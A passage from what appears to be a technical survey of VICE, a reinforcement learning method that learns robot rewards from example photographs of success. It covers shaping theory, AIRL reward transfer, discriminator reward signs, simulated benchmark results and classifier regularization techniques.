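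The survey divides distribution-matching methods into those that compare single states and those that compare transitions, meaning pairs of successive states. A classifier of single states can't distinguish an expert walking clockwise round a circle from a learner walking anticlockwise, because both visit the same places equally often. A classifier of transitions can, but using one assumes that the learner can make the expert's transitions.

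VICE can only compare single states, because separate photographs contain no transitions. This is an advantage for the mug, since the user doesn't care what path it took. But a task such as stirring a pot clockwise has no finished state to photograph, so success examples can't specify it.

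## What the learned reward looks like, and whether it counts as shaping

Fu and colleagues found that VICE could do better than an agent that received the true success signal, and they credit an "automated shaping effect". Reward shaping means rewarding progress before the goal is reached. A success example, such as a photograph of a mug on a coaster, doesn't show what to do while the mug is still at the far end of the table. The classifier isn't trained to measure progress either, so any rise in its output along the way is a by-product.

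### A corridor of five cells

In an invented example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor with the goal in cell 5. The success examples cluster at the goal and thin out to the left, and the untrained policy has the reverse distribution. The best plain state classifier has log-odds of $\log\rho_E(s)-\log\rho_\pi(s)$.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
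| Share of the success examples | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Share of the early policy's time | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds, early policy | −4.09 | −1.83 | 0 | 1.83 | 4.09 |
| Log-odds, policy spread evenly | −3.00 | −1.61 | −0.69 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds, policy matching the examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Early on, every step to the right raises the reward, starting from the first cell. As the policy improves, the slope shrinks. By the time the policy spends equal time in every cell, the difference in reward between the first and last cells has halved, from 8.19 to 4.09. When the two distributions match, the reward is zero everywhere.

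### Where the slope comes from

Part of the slope comes from overlap between the examples and the states the agent visits. In the corridor, $\log\rho_E$ alone rises by 4.09 from cell 1 to cell 5, because a few examples lie in the early cells. If every photograph showed the finished task, all the examples would lie in cell 5. An ideal classifier would then give cell 5 log-odds of 4.6 and cells 1 to 4 log-odds of minus infinity, so an agent in cell 1 couldn't use the log-odds of neighboring cells to choose a direction.

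Real classifiers are smoother than that. Suppose the classifier can only draw a straight line through the cell numbers. Whatever upward slope training gives it, each step to the right then raises the log-odds by the same amount, even though the examples show only cell 5. A neural network is much less rigid, but it still tends to give similar outputs for similar images. (Mixup, which a later section covers, imposes this kind of smoothness on purpose.)

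A smooth reward depends on how closely a state resembles the success examples, which may have little to do with how many steps remain. If the corridor is bent into a U, with cell 1 just across a wall from cell 5, a classifier that varies smoothly with map position may score cell 1 above cell 3. This rewards the agent for pressing against the wall.

The third source is the term $-\log\rho_\pi(s)$, which lowers the reward of states the policy visits often. Its effect can be seen alone if cells 1 to 4 each hold a 0.001 share of the examples and cell 5 holds the rest. Against the early policy, the log-odds in cells 1 to 5 are then −6.40, −5.52, −4.61, −3.69 and 4.60. The examples are equally rare in the first four cells, so the rise across those cells comes entirely from the policy visiting each one less often than the one before.

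*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* gives the general version. It splits the KL divergence into the average of $\log\rho_E$ and the entropy of the states the policy visits, and minimising the divergence raises both. This entropy gives the agent a reason to visit states it hasn't been to, unlike the entropy in part one, which only varied the actions.

The third term still only drives the agent to search for unfamiliar places. If the agent started in the middle of a longer corridor, this term would pull it as strongly towards the dead end as towards the other end. Fu and colleagues' experiments don't separate the three sources of the shaping effect, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

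### The potential-based shaping theorem

Researchers also use "shaping" in a stricter sense, for extra reward that speeds up learning and provably leaves the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses qualify. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add this to the task's reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

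$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a trial, the bonuses telescope, because each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In an endless task with a bounded potential, the first term on the right vanishes as $T$ grows. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. If trials can end, the potential has to be zero in every terminal state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

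The theorem's converse is that any other bonus that depends on transitions can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the dynamics and the task's reward. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on each lap. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading by explaining that a potential-based bonus can be positive on individual steps of a loop, and even on all of them with discounting, but going round the loop still can't raise the agent's total.

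Such a bonus can help even though it cancels, because it works like a good first guess at the values, which experience can then correct. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates as an agent that doesn't receive it but starts with the potential added to its value estimates.

### Why the VICE reward does not qualify

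In the corridor, suppose the user's real reward is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. For VICE's reward to count as potential-based shaping, the difference between the log-odds and this real reward (perhaps rescaled) would have to equal $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The difference depends only on the current cell, so $\Phi(s')$ must be the same wherever the agent goes next. If the agent can stand still or step to a neighboring cell, then neighboring cells must have equal potentials, so all five cells must have the same potential. The difference would then be the same in every cell, which is false for a reward that runs from −4.09 to 4.09.

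One case does qualify. If all the examples lie in cell 5 and the program keeps the log-odds from falling below −10, the reward is −10 in the first four cells and 4.6 in the last. This is the user's reward, scaled and shifted, and it preserves the best policy as long as all trials have the same length. But because it is the same in the first four cells, it doesn't guide the learner toward the fifth. A reward that depends only on the state is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only when it gives no such guidance.

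A reward can change during training and still count as shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts a proof that the potential may vary with time without changing the optimal policy, and describes a method that restores this guarantee for other bonuses by fading them out before training ends. VICE's reward also fades, but it does not qualify because there is no underlying task reward to take over.

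The best policy can stay the same even without the guarantee. With the early log-odds and trials of fixed length, going right and staying in cell 5 is still best. But if the trial ends on arrival at cell 5, the agent does better by waiting in cell 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting there forever collects 1.83 a step, or 18.3 in all, while moving on collects 1.83 + 0.9 × 4.09, or 5.5. If the program had used the log-odds as a potential, with zero at the terminal cell, waiting and moving on would each have added −1.83 in total, and the user's reward for arriving would have determined which was better.

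Updating the classifier reduces the loitering but doesn't remove it. If trials last 100 steps, a policy can match the examples exactly by spending 1, 4, 10, 25 and 60 steps in the five cells. It then spends a quarter of its time in cell 4, however long it trains. That's a problem only if the examples from cell 4 are carelessly taken photos rather than real successes.

A policy that does better than this by the user's standard gets a worse reward. Suppose it spends 1, 1, 3 and 5 per cent of its time in cells 1 to 4 and 90 per cent in cell 5. The log-odds for cells 1 to 5 become 0, 1.39, 1.20, 1.61 and −0.41, so the goal now has the lowest reward of any cell.

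### AIRL's shaping term

One version of AIRL puts the potential form into the network itself. Fu, Luo and Levine split the learned function into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The network $g$ is supposed to learn the reward and $h$ the shaping. The reason for the split is that $f$, when training succeeds, equals the advantage of each action. In a deterministic environment whose true reward $r$ depends only on the state, this is

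$$r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where $V$ is the value of a state under the best policy. The value terms are a potential-based bonus. They help in the training environment, but they describe which states are useful *there*. If a wall moves, they are wrong. Without $h$, the learned reward would have to absorb them.

Setting the two expressions equal gives $g(s)-h(s)+\gamma h(s')=r(s)-V(s)+\gamma V(s')$ for every possible transition. If we can match the terms in $s$ and $s'$ separately, then $h$ equals $V$ and $g$ equals $r$, each up to a constant.

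Separating them requires Fu, Luo and Levine's decomposability condition, which is that all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Our corridor satisfies the condition if the agent may stand still. If the agent must move at every step, the condition fails because no odd cell is linked to an even one.

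The failure matters when the learned reward is used in a different environment. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the learned reward includes an extra 1.9 in every odd cell and 1.9 less in every even cell. An agent that must alternate between odd and even cells gets the same total from these additions whatever route it takes, so we can't tell from its behavior whether they are there. But in a corridor where the agent can stand still, it can stay in cell 3 and collect an extra 1.9 at every step.

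Under the decomposability condition, the paper proves that any state-only reward that explains the best policy in one environment equals the true state-only reward up to a constant, and so gives the right policy under all other dynamics too. The paper calls such a reward "disentangled". A second theorem shows that only state-only rewards have this property. Its proof uses a robot with two buttons. One button leads to a place from which returning gives a reward of +1, and the other leads to a place from which returning gives −1. A reward of +1 for pressing the first button and −1 for pressing the second explains the same behavior. But if someone swaps the wires, that reward sends the robot forever to the place where returning gives −1.

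In the paper's experiments, the state-only version transferred. In random environments with 16 states and four actions, it recovered the true reward. The version that could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward, which produced behavior barely better than random once the transitions changed. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Training on the transferred state-only reward gave a score of 130.3, less than half the 315.5 from training on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −58.8.

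State-only rewards can also be too restrictive. On the HalfCheetah running task, with the environment unchanged, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

### Later analysis of reward transfer

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of rewards that explain a given policy. For an agent with entropy weight $\lambda$, one can pick any function $v$ of the state, and exactly one reward produces both the policy $\pi$ and the values $v$:

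$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

In an environment with 100 states, even observing the policy perfectly therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined. Cao and colleagues show that one can recover the reward up to a constant by observing the same expert under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

These results assume perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how wrong the recovered reward can be without it. In its example there are two states, and the expert wants to be in the second. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and almost no effect in the other. The formal condition for recovering the reward holds, yet a reward with its sign reversed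 explains the expert's behavior in both environments almost perfectly, because actions with so little effect reveal little about what the expert wants. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward tries to leave the state that the expert wanted.

The reversed reward depends only on the state, so a state-only form does not protect against this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much two environments differ. If they differ greatly, the learned reward can transfer to any dynamics, but a reward learned from a single environment can transfer only to similar dynamics.

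Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) are more optimistic in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider decomposability too restrictive and instead propose a condition on the rank of the transition matrix, which they show holds with high probability in large random environments. However, the corridor where the agent can't stand still satisfies this condition, and the alternating bonus described above still goes undetected there. Zhang et al.'s practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. They blame AIRL's poor transfer in other studies on the reinforcement learning algorithm, and report better results from learning the reward on-policy and then training the new policy off-policy.

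More recent work tries to choose informative training environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, request each new demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the still uncertain parts of the reward. They needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

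None of these guarantees applies directly to VICE, because they all concern an expert whose actions are (nearly) optimal, and a set of photographs contains no actions. It also contains no pairs of successive states, which AIRL's discriminator needs as positive examples to compute $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$.

### Reward sign and the length of a trial

The choice between $\log D$, $-\log(1-D)$ and the log-odds affects how steeply the reward rises at different distances from the goal. In the early corridor, $-\log(1-D)$ rises by only 0.13 between the first two cells and by 2.13 between the last two. With $\log D$ it is the other way round. So $\log D$ gives more guidance far from the goal, and $-\log(1-D)$ gives more close to it. The log-odds rise by about 2 at every step.

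The sign matters more when trials can end. Because most programs give no reward after the end, $-\log(1-D)$ favors prolonging a trial and $\log D$ favors ending it early. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) work through a small case in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, where the trial ends. Another policy loops back once from the second state to the first before going on to the goal. The table gives the rewards from an ideal discriminator trained against the looping policy, with natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99.

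| Reward | First to second | Second to goal | Second back to first | Total, direct route | Total, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| $\log D$ | −0.69 | −0.41 | −∞ | −1.09 | −∞ |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.69 | −∞ | 0.69 | −∞ |

With $-\log(1-D)$, the loop gets more reward than the expert's route, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as something the expert never does. The lowest reward a bad step can get is zero. With $\log D$, the direct route gets more reward than the loop, but an agent that could end the trial immediately would get 0, which is higher still.

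The log-odds can take either sign, but they also tend to favor ending the trial early. With an ideal classifier, their average over the policy's own states is the negative KL divergence, which is never above zero. In the early corridor, this average is −2.80 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the same effect in AIRL. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's behavior, so the rewards are mostly negative, and agents often learn to finish the trial early instead of imitating the expert.

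They also show how much the reward's sign can help an agent even when the discriminator is untrained. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must avoid falling, they froze an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the reward $-\log(1-D)$ was 0.69 for every step the robot stayed up. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, which was more than behavioral cloning achieved. A good score under this reward is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything. On simulated arm tasks that required finishing quickly, the same reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

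They fix this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the time after a trial ends. They add a "trial over" state to both the demonstrations and the policy's trials, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. Ending a trial then becomes attractive to the policy if the experts end theirs by succeeding, but not if they never end them.

Photographs of finished tasks don't record how trials end, so VICE can't learn this from its examples. The simplest protection is to give every trial the same fixed number of steps, as VICE's derivation already assumes. On a real robot, this means either not ending a trial early after a safety stop or a dropped mug, or penalizing the agent for the steps it skipped.

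### Reusing the final classifier

If the policy comes to match the success examples, a plain state classifier ends up outputting 0.5 everywhere, as GAIL's discriminator does. The finished classifier is then useless as an ordinary reward for training a second robot without adversarial training.

When the examples are photographs of finished tasks, no policy can match them, so the final classifier still distinguishes a mug on the coaster from a mug on its way there. But by then its negatives may come only from a competent policy, which no longer parks its gripper over the coaster. Fu, Luo and Levine describe this problem in AIRL's appendix. The reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward. They kept samples from the previous 20 rounds among the negatives, which they say only partly helps. A replay buffer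 that holds all past trials also keeps the negatives from older rounds.

In the 2018 form of VICE, the reward keeps some information even when the policy matches the examples perfectly, because $p_\theta$ then equals that policy's action probabilities. A second robot trained on this reward learns to copy the first robot's actions, which works if the robot and table are identical. In the 2019 form, the network takes only the image as input, and once the policy matches the examples, the remaining reward is roughly the policy's negative entropy in each state, which contains no information about mugs. Only AIRL's $g(s)$ is designed to stay useful after training, and it needs demonstrations.

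A user who has only photographs is safer running VICE again on the second robot. The photographs don't depend on any policy, and the user can add the first robot's stored failures to the new classifier's negatives if the two robots look alike on camera.

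## Simulated tasks: the adversarial classifier against a fixed one

The derivation of VICE has several gaps, including a missing state distribution and a target that no policy can reach, so only experiments can show how well the method works. In 2018, Fu and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, where they could compare it with a fixed classifier and the true success signal.

### Maze, Ant and Pusher

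In Maze, a point mass had to get through a small maze to a goal. The agent saw a 64 by 64 colour image from above and chose how hard to push the mass in each direction. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot three metres from its starting position, and it observed its joint angles and coordinates. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a goal, using a camera image and its own joint angles and velocities.

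The agents received 1,000 success examples for Maze, 500 for Ant and 10,000 for Pusher. A simulator can generate 10,000 success states almost instantly, but a person who photographed one every ten seconds would need about 28 hours. Each VICE run on Ant or Pusher also used 10 million samples from the agent's own practice (1,000 rounds of 10,000), while a Maze run used 750,000.

The baseline was the fixed classifier, trained on equal numbers of success examples and negatives from a random policy. A third agent received the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues included this agent to show how hard the tasks were, since the signal gives it information that VICE does not use. Outside a simulator, somebody would have to label every state the agent visits to provide that signal.

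The table gives the average distance to the goal at the end, over five random seeds, with the spread in brackets. Lower is better.

| Task and query | VICE | Fixed classifier | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
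| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

### VICE against the fixed classifier

The result is clearest on Pusher, where the gap between VICE and the fixed classifier under ALL is 16 times the spread of either. Fu and colleagues report on their project page that the policy trained on the fixed classifier maximized its reward without getting the block to the target, so it failed because it exploited the classifier, not because it was poorly optimized.

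On Ant, the fixed classifier hardly helped. The robot started three metres from the goal and ended 2.71 metres away under ALL and 3.93 metres away under ANY, which is farther than it started. VICE brought it to within about 0.6 metres under either query. If the bracketed figures are standard deviations, this difference is also too large to attribute to chance.

The Maze result is much weaker, because VICE's lead of about 0.15 is smaller than the spread of the runs. A random policy may well visit much of a small maze, in which case its negative examples would already cover most of the places a later policy could go.

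VICE did about equally well under ALL and ANY on all three tasks, although ANY fits goal-reaching best in theory. When Fu and colleagues set the event probabilities by hand, ANY at least brought the agent closer to the target at its closest point. Here they report only the final distance, which may hide a difference because ANY doesn't require the agent to stay at the goal.

### VICE against the true signal

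More surprisingly, VICE beat the true success signal on Pusher under ALL, with 0.09 against 0.17. It also did better on Ant, but the evidence there is weak. The true signal's 1.61 (1.35) could come from, for example, three runs that ended about 0.6 from the goal and two that ended about 3.1 away, roughly where they started. With five seeds, one or two more lucky runs for the true signal could have erased VICE's lead.

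On Maze, the true signal did best. VICE's average of 0.20 (0.19) could come from four runs that did as well as the true signal and one that stopped about 0.5 short. That would count against the paper's statement that VICE solved all three tasks consistently.

Fu and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of how badly the true signal did. In a caption in the paper's appendix, they report that it failed on the two harder tasks, but on the project page they report that it learned to push the block, only much more slowly than VICE. Its final distance on Pusher was about halfway between VICE's and the fixed classifier's, which doesn't show which account is right.

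For Pusher, they also trained an agent on the hand-engineered reward quoted earlier, and they describe VICE's performance as comparable. This is perhaps the most useful finding for someone with a real robot, because the engineered reward requires the block's position, which VICE's reward doesn't need.

### What the 2018 design can't separate

The experiments support the central claim about negative examples, at least on the two harder tasks. On those tasks, training produced a working policy when the classifier's negatives came from the current policy's states, but not when they came only from random behavior.

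But VICE also differs from this baseline in the amount of data it uses and the form of its classifier. On Ant, the fixed classifier learned from 500 negatives, while VICE collected 10,000 new samples in every round. Unlike the fixed classifier, VICE's discriminator also includes the policy's action probabilities. Fresh negatives are still the most likely cause of the improvement, because they should correct the kind of exploitation seen on Pusher. A comparison with an ordinary classifier retrained on the same fresh negatives would have tested this.

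The baseline is also weak. Random behavior is the obvious first source of negatives, but an engineer who watched the Pusher policy fail would probably add the states it reached to the negatives and retrain the classifier. These results don't show whether two or three rounds of retraining would have been enough, or whether the classifier has to keep changing throughout training.

The comparison with the true signal doesn't show why VICE did better. VICE's reward can rise as the agent approaches the goal, and it can also push the agent toward unfamiliar states. Either would help an agent that otherwise reaches the goal region only by chance, which fits VICE's advantage appearing only on the harder tasks. Fu and colleagues call the effect shaping, but they ran no test to distinguish it from better exploration. They could have given the true-signal agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states,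 or frozen a copy of the classifier partway through training and measured how quickly a new agent learned from it.

### VICE as a baseline in 2021

In 2021, VICE was a baseline for MURAL, a successor covered in the next section, and for Eysenbach and colleagues' recursive classification of examples (RCE). RCE trains a classifier to predict whether the agent will later solve the task. It labels the success examples 1 and computes the target for other state–action pairs from the classifier's prediction at the next step. The policy then favours actions with a high predicted chance of success, so RCE does not learn a separate reward.

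Seven of the tasks gave the agent the state directly. In five, a simulated Sawyer arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box or move an object between bins. In the other two, a simulated hand had to open a door or hammer in a nail. Each task came with 200 success examples. Three more tasks used images: reaching for an object at a random position, reaching for one of random size, and clearing an object off a table.

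Eysenbach and colleagues published their results as learning curves, without a table of scores. RCE did best on all seven state-based tasks. No baseline, including VICE, made progress on bin picking or hammering. SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for success examples and 0 for everything else, was the strongest of the older methods, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks. With images, VICE and the other baselines learned something about reaching, though more slowly than RCE, and none learned to clear the table.

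Their explanation is that RCE "cuts out the middleman" by not learning a reward. VICE first learns a reward and then learns values from it, so errors in the reward carry over into the values, and the reward model adds settings to tune and more chances for bugs. As support, they point out that SQIL, which also has no learned reward, was faster than the other baselines on the image tasks.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments don't isolate it. RCE updated its predictions from ten steps ahead as well as one, while their version of SQIL did not. Without the ten-step updates, RCE did substantially worse on pushing and drawer opening. For bin picking, they found that RCE's predictions were too small, so they also changed how it combined its two classifiers, which helped a good deal.

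Their version of VICE also differed somewhat from the 2018 one. It was off-policy and used a plain state classifier, so it had neither the policy term in the discriminator nor the ANY recursion. It also had no gradient penalty, a common way to stabilise such classifiers. That omission can't be the whole explanation, because DAC, the off-policy method of Kostrikov and colleagues, had the penalty and still did worse than SQIL.

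The tasks may suit VICE less well. In the success examples for pushing, the gripper always touches the puck. A policy that touches the puck without moving it therefore already matches the examples in part, and the classifier must then reward moving the puck closer to its goal even when it is still far away. The classifier also has less data, with 200 examples instead of Pusher's 10,000. RCE needed only 20 examples for pushing and one for opening the drawer, but it too failed when Eysenbach and colleagues tried image versions of the seven harder tasks.

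*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) later compared these methods using the same kind of success examples, again 200 per simulated task, and included the tasks from the RCE paper. SQIL significantly outperformed both RCE, which had led the earlier comparison, and DAC. A method without a learned reward therefore still outperformed DAC, the method in the test most closely related to VICE.

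### Comparisons since 2025

No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to run VICE by name. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) come closest in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*. They cite VICE among the methods they say they will outperform, but do not include it as a baseline.

Their method trains a discriminator to tell successful episodes from unsuccessful ones, then adds its log-odds, within limits, to a reward of 1 for success. It therefore needs a true success signal, which VICE does without, and its positive examples include the steps that led to success. The baseline most like VICE is an adapted form of GAIL. It keeps the successes from the robot's first trials as fixed positives and treats everything the robot does later as negative. (Unlike VICE, it also receives the true success reward.)

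Tsao and colleagues did better than this baseline on simulated kitchen tasks, where they improved robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. In one set of three tasks, their method reached about 90 per cent success while the other methods failed to improve. But when they trained new policies from scratch with 200 demonstrations, ordinary GAIL did just as well. They suggest that a new policy fails so often at first that both discriminators train on nearly the same negatives.

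They also measured what happens when successes end up among the negatives, as they do in VICE once the policy improves. In a can-moving task, they replaced some of the failed trials in the negative set with successful ones. The more successes they mixed in, the more slowly the agent learned. The test used whole episodes instead of outcome images, but it suggests that treating all of the policy's states as negatives slows learning in VICE.

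One of their baselines added an exploration bonus for unfamiliar states to the true success reward. It did worse than the discriminator's reward on the kitchen tasks, so this kind of bonus can't replace the discriminator there. However, the kitchen policies could already succeed some of the time, so finding the goal was less of an obstacle than it was for the arm in Pusher.

Other recent papers compare different methods altogether. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) includes Rank2Reward, which still trains a discriminator on demonstrations and the policy's own trials but weights it by a separate estimate of progress. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses five simulation baselines, all of them reward models built on vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text. One of them scores the progress of a robot's attempt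 from 1 to 5.

These models start with far more knowledge than a classifier trained on 500 success states, but freezing them can cause a milder form of the 2018 failure. On a drawer-opening task in *CriticHack*, training on a frozen reward model made the robot succeed more often but also open the wrong drawer more often. Training on the true reward increased only the successes. The task, layout and learning algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the reward. These comparisons did not test whether retraining the reward model on the policy's new failures, as VICE does, would remove the wrong-drawer errors.

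## Why training becomes unstable, and what has been shown to help

VICE can solve a task with one random seed and fail with another, as happened when Singh and colleagues ran an off-policy version with five seeds on simulated door opening. The classifier and the policy each learn from the other's current output, so a fault in either soon causes a fault in the other.

Several faults can make training unstable, and they often occur together. Researchers have tested some remedies by comparing results with and without them. They report others as necessary without such a comparison, which is weaker evidence.

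### A classifier that separates the two sets perfectly

Early in training, the classifier's job is much easier than the policy's. In a few updates, the classifier can learn to tell a mug on a coaster from an arm waving over an empty table, while the policy may need thousands of attempts to push the mug onto the coaster. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) warn in *Self-Improving Robots* that an accurate classifier gives a sparse reward, especially at this stage.

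When the success examples and the policy's states don't overlap, logistic regression has no finite best solution, because more extreme outputs always lower its loss. Suppose the mug's position runs from 0 to 10. The success examples are all at 10, the policy has only reached positions 0 to 2, and the classifier's log-odds are $w(x-6)$. With $w=1$, the classifier's output $D$ is 0.0025 at position 0 and 0.018 at position 2, so the reward $-\log(1-D)$ rises slightly as the mug moves forward. With $w=10$, both outputs are below $10^{-17}$, so the reward is effectively zero everywhere the policy goes.

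The log-odds would still slope upwards here, but only because this classifier is linear. A neural network's output can stay flat over all the states the policy visits and then jump somewhere in the gap, and the data don't determine where. Singh and colleagues compare learning from such a hard boundary to learning from a sparse reward.

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) plots the rewards that different classifiers produce in a simple maze, where the agent starts at the top left and the success examples lie at the bottom right. An ordinary classifier trained to convergence gave almost no signal away from the goal. Weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) and early stopping made the reward smoother, but the smoother reward had misleading peaks and didn't pick out the goal accurately.

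### Mixup, gradient penalty and spectral normalization

Mixup smooths the classifier by training it on blends of its own data. It takes two inputs $s_i$ and $s_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and mixes both in the same proportion:

$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes near-equal blends more common. Singh and colleagues used $\alpha=1$, which makes every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, a blend of 30 per cent success image and 70 per cent failure image gets the label 0.3. This trains the classifier to output intermediate values between failures and successes.

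Blending two photographs produces a double exposure, though, not a picture of the mug partway to the coaster. Mixup therefore guarantees a gradual change in pixel values, but that change may not follow progress on the task. When Singh and colleagues compared training with and without mixup, it helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt pushing.

A gradient penalty acts on the classifier's slope directly. Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023), in *REBOOT*, a system for teaching a robot hand to turn objects, add this term to the classifier's loss:

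$$10\,\big(\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert_2-1\big)^2$$

The gradient's length measures how fast the output changes with the input. The penalty is 160 for a length of 5 and 10 for a length of 0, so it discourages both steep and flat regions, but steep ones much more. It applies only at the inputs in the training batch.

Spectral normalization limits the classifier's slope everywhere. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the most that matrix can stretch any input. For example, if a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most eightfold, its weights are divided by eight. If the functions between the layers don't stretch differences either, the log-odds of two images can't differ by more than the distance between the images.

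Hu and colleagues found mixup and the gradient penalty "essential" for stabilising VICE on images. Sharma and colleagues say regularising the classifier is critical, and use mixup, spectral normalisation, and random crops and shifts of the images. These reports from experience are good reasons to try the combination, but each system used several regularisers together, so they don't show how much each one contributes. Mixup has the best evidence of these techniques, though the results are inconsistent.

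### Memorizing a small set of examples

If a user supplies ten photographs of success, the network can learn to recognise them by incidental details, such as the lighting or the exact angle of a mug's handle. It then scores those ten highly and everything else near zero, including a properly placed mug that looks slightly different, so the policy can complete the task and receive almost no reward.

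Singh and colleagues say this is why VICE needs so many examples, which they put at around 50,000 for images. Random crops and shifts are easy to apply and partly help, because they turn each photograph into many slightly different ones. But shifting a picture of a mug in one position doesn't show the classifier another acceptable position.

One remedy is to collect more success examples during training. At fixed intervals, the program picks the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last query and asks the user whether it is a success. If the user says yes, the program adds the state to the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because VICE already treats every visited state as a negative.

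They tested these queries in simulation, starting with ten goal images per task and running each method with five seeds. VICE solved the pushing task with or without queries. With queries, it opened the door nearly 100 per cent of the time, while some runs without them failed. Queries also helped a great deal on ball picking. The two versions of VICE differ only in the queries, so these results are good evidence that the extra labels help.

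These results don't show that memorization was the whole problem, because the queries also partly correct the labels of the policy's own successes. A confirmed success is added to the positives but also stays among the stored negatives. It is then one of only eleven positives and perhaps one of 25,000 negatives, so if the classifier sees equal numbers of each, its best output for that image is above 0.999.

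### Real successes with negative labels

Without queries, VICE labels all the policy's successes as negatives. An ideal classifier can handle this, but a real one can learn to rely on any feature that distinguishes the policy's states from the user's photographs, such as a shadow of the robot's arm. That feature predicts the label perfectly, even when the mug is on the coaster in both.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted AIRL to train language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A classifier is trained to distinguish expert solutions from the model's own, and its log-odds become the model's reward. They note that labelling all expert solutions positive and all model solutions negative teaches the classifier to recognise style instead of good reasoning.

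They therefore also label a model's solution positive if its final answer matches the expert's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised a small model's accuracy on the first attempt from 31 to 56 per cent. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the learned reward scored the correct one higher 77 per cent of the time, up from 62.

Next they added expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a flipped arithmetic sign, to the negatives. These have the expert's style but faulty reasoning, so style no longer predicts the label. Accuracy hardly changed, but the reward now ranked the correct solution higher 85 per cent of the time. In robotics, the equivalent would be to photograph near misses in the same setting and lighting as the successes.

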